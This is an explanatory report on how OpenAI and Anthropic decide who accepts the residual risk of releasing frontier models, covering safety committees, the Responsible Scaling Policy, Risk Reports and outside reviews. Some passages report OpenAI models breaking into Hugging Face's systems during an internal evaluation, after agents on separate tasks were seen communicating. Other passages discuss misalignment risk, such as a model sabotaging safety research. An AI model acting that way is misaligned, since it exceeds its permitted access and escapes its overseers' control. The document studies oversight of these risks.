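A chief executive who accepts a residual risk depends on the people who estimate it. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of a public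 share sale.

OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. As of Constantin's August 18 update, the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story.

Both sides describe senior staff who each handle one area of risk, but they disagree about whether those people are still a team. The answer matters most for the total risk of a release, which nobody might assess if each specialist looks at only one area. In OpenAI's account, all three leaders report to Jain, so she could add up the risks. The denial doesn't settle whether she does so or whether the total reaches the chief executive.

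The dispute doesn't change who accepts the risk. Appendix B gives the advisory role to the SAG, which is a different body from the Preparedness team, and the final decision to the chief executive. But reorganizing the people who produce the estimates could change what the SAG and the chief executive see.

### One person with the last word

When the chief executive alone accepts the risk, it is clear who is responsible. If a committee approved a release that went wrong, each member could blame the others. One person can also consider the model's total risk.

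Another advantage is that the chief executive controls the money and can pay for safety measures that an advisory group could only recommend. Appendix B makes leadership responsible for both funding safety work and accepting the remaining risk, so the same person can choose between the two. Safety measures can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. The August pauses also delayed the company's research.

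Speed is a weaker argument. OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that Astra might be Critical and announced its response the next day. A company does need to move that fast when it discovers a danger, but mostly to stop a model, and it can let several people do that without letting any of them approve a release alone. A launch can usually wait two weeks for an advisory group to finish its work. The exceptions would be urgent releases, such as an improved safeguard or a tool for defenders against an attack already under way.

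The main objection is that the person who accepts the risk also answers for the company's revenue. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and a company that delays a model can lose customers. Jackson notes that some users responded to the GPT-6.1 decision by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and that OpenAI announced it a day before its annual developer conference. He credits the company for holding the model back but argues that no private company should make this decision, because its competitors may be less careful and all of them have strong financial reasons to release.

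The GPT-6.1 decision is some evidence against this objection, since OpenAI gave up a launch at an awkward moment. But GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than a month, so OpenAI still had a leading model to sell while it postponed an upgrade. Holding back GPT-6 Astra would have been much more expensive, and OpenAI released it after a few weeks' delay.

Another problem is that the chief executive appoints the advisers. A SAG member who opposes a launch may soon afterward need the chief executive to renew their appointment. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has removed anyone for objecting, and a chief executive who wants good advice has reason to appoint people who will give it. Still, members can foresee that they might not be reappointed if they object too often. NASA dealt with this problem by giving its technical authorities their own chain of command.

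OpenAI could fix the appointment problem and still have one person decide. The board could choose the SAG's members for longer terms, and the company could publish the SAG's recommendation and the decision-maker's name with each release. The chief executive could still overrule the group, as NASA's administrator did in 2006, but the public would know who had done so and against what advice. The conflict over revenue is harder to remove, because anyone senior enough to accept the risk on OpenAI's behalf also has a stake in the company's success. Jackson would have governments assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

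## OpenAI's board safety committee: a power to stop releases

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can stop a release that the chief executive has approved. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines the committee's rights, so outsiders can't tell whether a major model needs the committee's approval or can be released unless the committee objects.

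### From a failed dismissal to a safety committee

OpenAI's directors used a much larger power in November 2023, when they removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, one of those directors, later testified that he had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year. The board had the right to dismiss Altman but couldn't run the company without the staff. Employees protested, and Altman returned five days after his removal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

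The board created the Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024. Less than ten days earlier, OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people (Fortune, 2024). The committee had four directors, including D'Angelo and Altman, and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security (OpenAI, 2024). At first it could only make recommendations to the full board, so Altman would have helped advise the board on his own decisions.

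In September 2024, after a 90-day review, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, with Kolter as chair. According to Peters, a reporter at The Verge, the committee also gained the authority to delay a launch over safety concerns. Its other members were D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman was no longer a member.

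### What the committee may halt

OpenAI described this authority in two different ways in early 2025. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published in February, said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Under the Preparedness Framework, as updated that April, the committee can review decisions and require reports from the company's leadership, but the full board holds the power to reverse decisions.

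The committee's position became stronger when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the restructuring after OpenAI made a set of commitments.

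The nonprofit's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) lets the committee require measures to reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee may do this even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the Delaware attorney general's statement describes a similar power to stop a new product.

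If the Safety Advisory Group and Altman both found the virology model's safeguards sufficient, the committee could still block the model's release. It could also ask for a milder restriction, such as limiting the virology answers to verified researchers.

The committee can also act on harms that the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover. In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's work covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues" that arise with widely used AI. A chatbot that damages its users' mental health would be an example.

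It is less clear whether the committee can halt training or internal testing. Stopping a release is the strongest measure the memorandum names, but it also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, which include its practices in developing models. The distinction mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation, which a power over releases alone could not have prevented.

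### Only the mission counts

The company's charter must require its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they deal with safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most tasks) benefits all of humanity. On safety and security, the directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", and the rule also covers the committee's decisions.

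On paper, this gives third parties considerable protection. An ordinary company director weighs a dangerous release mainly by the harm it could do to the company. A member of this committee must count the possible victims of a biological attack as part of the humanity the mission serves, and must ignore how a delay would affect the share price.

The rule still allows commercial arguments that are also claims about what would benefit humanity. A director could argue that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead, or that revenue from the model pays for safety research. The memorandum applies the rule to directors and committee members without mentioning officers. The rule clearly binds Altman when he votes as a director, but less clearly when he accepts a residual risk as chief executive.

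### Nine people on both boards

The committee belongs to the nonprofit, but nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also served on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring. The exception was Kolter, who as the committee's chair isn't allowed to be a company director but may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes undertakings that gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to find a second director who would not sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on evaluating AI models for the US government. He also joined the safety committee, and is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

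That means nine of the eleven directors serve on both boards. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all still on the safety committee, they are three of its five members. A majority of the committee would then help oversee the company's business but have to disregard its profits when the committee meets. OpenAI promised these directors annual training on their duties to each board, but training can't remove the conflict.

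Christiano's appointment is the best evidence that the foundation wants members who will challenge the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and called the figures subjective. He could hold these views and still approve a particular release, since one model may add little to the total risk, but management can't assume he will.

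### Two requests for a delay

Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the jury decided in OpenAI's favor, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Not For Private Gain quotes him from the transcript as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions its questions, or its requests for more data before a final review, had also delayed a model. He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

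Kolter testified under oath and is the person best placed to know, so the committee has almost certainly delayed releases. His account also weakens a criticism from the time of the restructuring. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

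But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed in the meantime. "Requested" is also weaker than "ordered". If the company agreed each time, nobody knows what would happen if it refused. There is no public record of the committee permanently blocking a model.

There is also no sign that the committee caused the best-known delay of 2026, when OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributed that decision to the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI gave a long account of the slowdown on August 18 without mentioning the committee. The committee may have taken part in that decision, or in the one to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company hasn't said so.

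### Learning what management doesn't report

A committee can't object to a danger it hasn't heard about. During the Musk trial, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, an expert witness on nonprofit governance answered that a board could not accept such conduct. The expert assumed the allegation was true and did not vouch for it. If it was true, giving the directors more authority would not have stopped the release, because they would have had no reason to use it.

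Most of the committee's information still comes through the company. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests and write the reports it requests. Kolter receives what the company's board regularly receives, plus any other safety information shared with that board. The memorandum does not entitle him to warnings that engineers don't pass on.

The Hugging Face incident illustrates the danger. In May, OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were communicating, but didn't understand why it mattered. On June 27 they linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The evaluations resumed on July 7 after a short interruption, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems, though OpenAI did have the committee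 oversee the later investigation.

Internal auditors, who report to the board, could help with this problem. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) says that these auditors should have unrestricted access to the company's information. At an AI developer, they could examine the models, the systems around them (such as monitoring and access controls), or the company's governance. A governance audit would check whether the company followed its release rules, whether staff reported problems to their superiors, and who overrode any rules.

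For the virology model, a governance auditor could compare the testers' original report with the version the committee received. If the testers estimated a 0.6 percent annual chance of an attack and the committee saw only the 0.12 percent estimate, the auditor would find the gap without knowing any virology. Judging which estimate was better would require an audit of the model itself. Gomez and colleagues rate model audits as the most expensive kind and the quickest to go out of date, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards.

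Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would also come too late for two out of three releases. They consider quarterly, rapid and continuous audits, which would catch more but interrupt the development and safety teams more often. They found little evidence that outside checks on AI developers cover governance.

OpenAI has promised an audit and risk committee of independent directors on the company's board. Auditors who reported to it would be independent of management, but their findings would reach the safety committee only indirectly. Kolter could hear those findings by attending the meetings, though having the auditors report directly to his committee would be more reliable.

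The committee also needs staff to read what it receives. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. This should be easy to fix, because the company must provide the personnel the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree.

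Outsiders and employees can fill some of the gap. In November 2026 OpenAI announced embedded assessments, in which four research organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their findings would help the committee most if the organizations reported to it directly. Employees may have become a less dependable source. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee that their firing had left former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but the committee depends on staff to raise concerns, so it has good reason to look into the claim.

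### Time to object and freedom to do it

Even a well-informed committee can receive the evidence too late. Kolter's reference to a "final review" suggests the committee sees major models before launch, but none of the public documents sets a minimum review period. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after declaring its safeguards sufficient. The committee may have had weeks to study the evidence, or only those two days.

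A late objection is also harder to make. Once the company has announced a date and customers have planned around it, a two-week delay for more testing looks like a crisis. If a rule required the company to give the committee the complete test results at least two weeks before any launch, the committee could ask for more work while such a request was still routine.

Committee members' positions are more secure than those of Safety Advisory Group members, who depend on the chief executive, Sam Altman, for reappointment. Altman has one of eleven votes on the foundation's board, so he can't dismiss a committee member alone. But the foundation has promised to notify California only of material changes to the committee's authority, and replacing a troublesome member might not count as one.

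The prospect of reward is harder to rule out as an influence on committee members than the threat of dismissal. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer, so holding back a model could hurt his own business. He also voted to remove Altman in 2023, so a commercial tie doesn't always ensure loyalty. Even so, appointing directors without such ties would avoid doubts about conflicts of interest.

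The 2023 crisis suggests that employees could also pressure the committee, because they may lose money or because they believe in the product. Delaying a launch is much less provocative than dismissing a chief executive, so the committee can probably expect more patience than the old board got. The committee would be in a weaker position if it had to stop a model on which the company's finances depended.

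### If the committee does nothing

The committee's various powers have different effects when it fails to act:

| Power | Who holds it | If the holder does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Review decisions and require reports | The committee | The release goes ahead |
| Reverse a decision | The full board | The release goes ahead |
| Require safeguards or halt a release | The committee | The release goes ahead |
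| Approve the company's safety and security actions | The committee | No release, if the contract requires approval in advance |

The approval right could therefore be the most important of these, but it is also the least clear. The memorandum promises an "effective" approval right "consistent with current practice". That could mean that the company can't release a major model until the committee agrees, or that it informs the committee and proceeds unless the committee objects. The contract would show which reading is correct, but only the parties and the attorneys general are known to have it.

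If the committee can only halt releases, Altman or the person he designates accepts the residual risk, as the Preparedness Framework provides. If every major release needs the committee's agreement, the committee accepts the risk with him, and the framework's statement that leadership makes "all final decisions" is out of date. The statement may well be out of date, because OpenAI wrote the framework before the restructuring and it still refers to a single board.

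A requirement of prior approval would protect the committee from being bypassed, since a launch it hadn't heard about would break the contract. But five part-time directors could delay small updates or urgent security fixes, so the company would need an exception for these, and someone would have to decide what qualified.

### A veto that nobody uses

The number of blocked releases may understate the committee's influence. If managers expect it to object to a weak classifier, they will fix the classifier before submitting the model, and the committee will have nothing to block. Kolter's testimony offers some support for this, because the company apparently complied with his committee's requests without resistance and so had reason to anticipate them.

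How well this works depends on how likely the committee is to notice a problem. Suppose that fixing a weakness in the classifier takes 14 days, and that the launch slips by 30 days if the committee discovers the weakness and halts the release. If the committee had a 10 percent chance of noticing, submitting the model unfixed would add an expected delay of three days, so managers who cared only about the launch date would take that risk. They would fix the weakness first only if the chance were above about 47 percent. A committee that relies on management for its information may have a much lower chance of noticing.

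Outsiders can't easily distinguish a committee that managers take seriously from one they ignore, because neither blocks many releases. They can tell the two apart by looking at what changed before the final review. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose, in the annual public report that the California memorandum requires, when and how the committee used its powers. A list of the safeguards the committee asked for, and of the models those safeguards delayed, would be more informative than a count of vetoes.

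## Anthropic: two officers decide, and sometimes the board and trust must agree

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer together accept the residual risk of its models. The Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the company's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026 and appears to be the latest, gives the two officers "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models.

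The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. The decision needs their approval only if a comparison with other developers' models plays a major role in the case for going ahead.

### From a draft to a decision

The two officers base their decision on a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then look for weak reasoning and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The officers receive the draft with these comments. After approving it, they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the trust.

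Suppose the virology model belonged to Anthropic, and two testers objected that the draft used the 0.12 percent estimate when 0.6 percent was more realistic. The officers could approve the report anyway, but the objection would still reach the board and the trust, unlike the engineers' objections before the Challenger launch, which never reached the top officials. The drawback of Anthropic's procedure is that the directors would read the objection only after the officers had decided.

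A Risk Report covers all the models Anthropic has released, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier reports covered. Anthropic described the first, its February *Risk Report* (2026), as an assessment of its activities as a whole. Someone therefore accepts the total risk, which a company can easily overlook when separate managers each accept one risk.

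But Anthropic doesn't time its Risk Reports to its releases. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves individual deployments based on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it publicly deploys a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The policy doesn't require either officer to sign anything.

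### The second officer

A second approver adds protection only if that person can refuse. Read literally, the policy requires both officers to approve, so either could stop a release. It has no rule for settling a disagreement between them, and it doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the chief executive does, an officer who refuses too often could lose the job.

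The job has gone to very senior people. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. A co-founder is harder to sideline than a hired manager, but probably also has a large financial stake in the company's success.

Campos and colleagues would not let a chief risk officer decide on releases, but Anthropic's officer approves deployments under the policy and also oversees it, interprets it and proposes changes to it. Employees who suspect a violation can report it to an executive outside the officer's chain of command, and a report about the officer's conduct must reach at least one director. These channels are more useful against misconduct than against a lenient reading of an ambiguous rule, which may not be a violation.

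### Who decides that the board and trust must approve?

The marginal-risk clause is one of those ambiguous rules. If marginal risk analysis "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so it is not approved if either stays silent. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's rule on rival releases, which leaves the decision with the chief executive.

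Suppose the officers thought the virology model's 0.6 percent annual chance of a serious attack was too high, but then learned that nine out of ten people their model refused could get the same answers from a competitor. Releasing the model would then raise the annual chance of an attack by only about 0.06 percentage points. If the officers released the model for that reason, the board and the trust would have to agree.

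Decisions usually rest on several reasons. The officers might also argue that the model would speed up vaccine research and that a better classifier was a month away. The policy has no test for whether the comparison played a major role, though a sensible one would be whether the officers would have approved the model without it. The policy also doesn't specify who decides this. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so the question presumably goes to one of the two people whose authority the clause limits.

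A separate disclosure rule applies when Anthropic considers the absolute risk from AI systems like its own to be high across the industry and relies even partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in the Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected the assessment. The directors and trustees could read that explanation and object that they should have had a vote.

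The officers could also rely on competition without invoking marginal risk. Every Risk Report must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks. In February the company concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept Anthropic able to do useful things, such as developing practical safety measures and informing the public about AI. This argument depends on Anthropic keeping up with competitors, but it concerns benefits rather than marginal risk. If the officers classified it that way, they could approve a dangerous model without asking anyone else.

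### From an acceptable level to a cost-benefit test

Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI notes that the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

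The difference matters most for a useful but dangerous model. If the highest acceptable risk were 0.5 percent a year, a virology model with a 0.6 percent risk would have had to wait for a better classifier under version 2.2, however much it helped vaccine researchers. Under version 3, the officers can release it if they judge that the benefits are large enough. They already had discretion under version 2.2, because somebody had to decide what "acceptable" meant, but version 3 also lets them weigh benefits against risks.

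Anthropic made the change mainly because it worried that careful developers would pause while careless ones set the pace. The company acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid. The current policy therefore calls for a strong argument that a model is safe and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

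Anthropic has kept part of the old promise as conditional commitments. If it has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will at least match their safeguards, again delaying if necessary. If Anthropic has a close competitor with weak safeguards, the policy allows it to pause but doesn't commit it to do so, and commercial pressure to release would be strongest in that case.

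The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects to AI companies changing their thresholds as their models approach them. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but since May 2026 it has covered only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic's models may well have met the old threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company found in August that they might give such attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

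In a list of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) said the new wording better matches the threat that worries it. That could be true, since a model that saves an expert some time is much less dangerous than one that replaces the expert. Mowshowitz accepts that companies sometimes have good reason to loosen a rule, but wants a much higher standard of justification, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold.

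The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The directors therefore have more control over the policy than over releases. Refusing to loosen a threshold may be their best way to influence a later release decision on which they have no vote.

### What the trust can do

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 as a body of people with no financial stake in the company, and designed it to elect a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. This could give the trust a great deal of power, because the board can replace the chief executive. But it is a slow way to influence a launch two weeks away, and the failed dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 shows how badly such a fight can go.

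More specific powers came with version 3.2 of the policy in April 2026. The trust can now

- request an outside review of a Risk Report or any part of it, in public or in private,
- approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects, and
- expect regular briefings on the company's training, tests, safeguards and risk analyses.

The trust can also declare that the public version of a report omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. If the report covers a highly capable model, that declaration makes an outside review mandatory.

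The trust cannot block an ordinary release under the policy. It can only ask for another opinion, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can order a halt. Outside reviewers would normally give that opinion after the decision, because they receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic plans to work toward finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust consider a report. The reviewers could affect the decision if they also finished before the two officers approved the report.

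### Low, very low and contested

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering its models as of July 15. In February it had rated three of its four catastrophic risks as very low. It rated the fourth, novel chemical and biological weapons, as low but with substantial uncertainty.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low in August. Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for instance by sabotaging safety research. The rating for automated research also appears to have risen. The February table listed it as very low, though a cybersecurity blog post, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), described it as staying at low.

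According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" because it was less certain after incidents during cybersecurity tests, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The company had given Claude access to internal messages and documents and asked it to check the draft report for omissions. Claude reported that the rating had been "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also criticized one section as more reassuring than the evidence supported. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report.

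Mowshowitz leans toward "medium" and points out that nothing strictly defines the difference between very low, low and medium. Two people can both say "low" and accept very different risks. Numbers would make the disagreement easier to resolve, because if one executive had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and another at 1 percent, they could have compared their evidence.

The ratings also affect who must approve the report. If the officers consider every risk low, they have little need to argue that competitors are just as dangerous, so they can probably approve the report without the board or the trust. The August ratings suggest that this happened. In the military, an engineer's rating can similarly keep a decision with the program manager the engineer works for. The rating and the decision are more closely linked at Anthropic, because the two officers approve the rating themselves.

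### Reviews the trust didn't request

The trust did not use its new power to request an outside review of the August report. The Next Web put such a review first on its list of things that would settle the remaining questions, and Mowshowitz wants the trust to request one next time at the latest. The trustees may have been satisfied with their briefings, or known that Anthropic had already arranged reviews of some sections.

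The evaluator METR carried out two of them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions at its request. But it could have vetoed publication, and reviewers who know this may hesitate to be harsh.

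For its other review, METR had far more access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, although Anthropic had concluded that they had not. METR had also examined the same section of the February report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

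The two reviews of the August report are useful second opinions, but they appeared 67 and 83 days after it. The second came out four days before Anthropic's safety report on a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Neither review covered biological weapons, the area where Anthropic had disclosed its most serious mistake.

### Eleven months without the filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapon classifiers did not run on conversations between its models and outside contractors, who rated and tested the models through special platforms. The Next Web's account of the August report gives figures of roughly 50,000 contractors and about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off blocking and record-keeping, so the company's reviewers had nothing to look at.

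Other firms had vetted the contractors, and many of those firms couldn't have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic thought someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of them.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and deliberate safety testing accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen test conversations. They found a handful that could have had both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clear misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. That conclusion depends partly on how well Sonnet 5 recognizes dangerous conversations, but many obvious attempts at misuse would have been hard to miss.

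Anthropic published the February Risk Report while the filters were still off. It later acknowledged that it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and it corrected its February rating for known types of weapons from very low to low. The officers who approved the report had therefore accepted a smaller risk than the real one, and nobody had accepted the rest because nobody knew about it.

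The invented virology model shows how large such an error can be. Its classifier and account checks reduce 500 dangerous answers a month to ten. If a wrong setting disabled the classifier and deleted the records that the account checks need, all 500 would get through. The annual chance of a serious attack would rise from 0.12 percent to about 6 percent, while the approved risk assessment still listed 0.12 percent. Anthropic's gap was much less dangerous because it affected only its contractors, but the approval process would not have caught a larger one either.

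More approvers would not have helped, because the board, the trust and any outside reviewer with only the report would have had the same incomplete information. Technical auditors might have found the problem by sending a forbidden request through every route to the model and checking whether the classifier stopped it. Anthropic thinks the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems remain undetected. A cautious officer would therefore allow for unknown failures when judging a risk, particularly one rated very low in the report.

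The policy did require Anthropic to tell the public. If its safeguards differ from those described in a Risk Report, the company must correct them or report the change, generally in the next Risk Report. This process is slower than the military's, under which an official has to accept a revised risk. Anthropic found the gap in April and published the corrected rating in August.

### Mythos Preview and the partners

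Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected partners instead of releasing it to everyone. People disagree about whether the partners received it before Anthropic published the discussion of the model's risks that the policy required.

Such a dispute can arise under the current rules. Anthropic has to publish a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors. When it uses a model only internally and determines that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days from that determination to publish one. A release to a few dozen companies falls between these two cases. If it counts as public, the analysis is due on the day the partners get access, but if it counts as internal, they could be using the model for weeks before outsiders read about its risks.

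These rules can't show what Anthropic was required to do in this case, because the company revised its approach to such analyses in version 3.3, in May 2026. A clearer rule would require the analysis before anyone outside the company gets access to the model. Partners could still receive it early to fix weaknesses in their own software, but they and the public would know what risk the company had accepted by sharing it.

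In its published risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic didn't consider these errors a significant danger in this model, but warned that the same standard of rigor "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

A later lapse involved the same model. In April an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reported that the key gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

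### A threshold in the prospectus

Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, so potential investors are now also an audience for its risk decisions. On November 10, 2026, the company amended its prospectus, the document that describes it to those investors, to disclose that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that in an earlier amendment the company had said only that it "may imminently" do so.

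A company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates AI progress. The second test requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the normal rate, with automation as a plausible cause. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81-fold.

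Anthropic based its November determination on the progress it expects from future models. Its safety report on Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but only a report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has itself crossed the threshold, can make outside review compulsory. The company may therefore have met the threshold without triggering that requirement. Its conditional promises to delay can also apply to a highly capable model that it will develop imminently.

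US law makes companies liable for serious misstatements in a prospectus, so Anthropic has a strong reason to be accurate there. But that liability protects people who buy the shares and does little for someone harmed by a model. The sale will bring in more owners who could lose money if a launch is delayed, which makes the trustees' lack of a financial stake more important.

On November 30 Anthropic gave up some revenue anyway by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy allows such a pause even when none of the conditional promises applies. Amodei (2026) announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need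 to slow down enough to steer it safely. He also called for laws that would require risk assessments and audits and limit the speed of development.

A pause in general release doesn't by itself stop Anthropic from using new models internally, where automated research would take place. In August the company was already using an unreleased system called Model 2. On a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's researchers had solved, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz, the company thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent.

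Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before deploying it internally, and at first used it only where controls were better. The review was much shorter than one for a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among key staff. The Responsible Scaling Officer's authority covers internal deployments. The board and the trust can learn about them in briefings, but the public has to wait for a later Risk Report.

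## Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI: who approves a release

OpenAI and Anthropic name the officers who accept the residual risk of their models, but five other large developers are less clear. Meta names two officers but contradicts itself about whether the junior one can approve a release alone. Microsoft leaves the decision to a group of executives or their delegates. Amazon refers only to "senior leadership", Google DeepMind refers to a "governance function" without identifying it, and xAI doesn't identify anyone.

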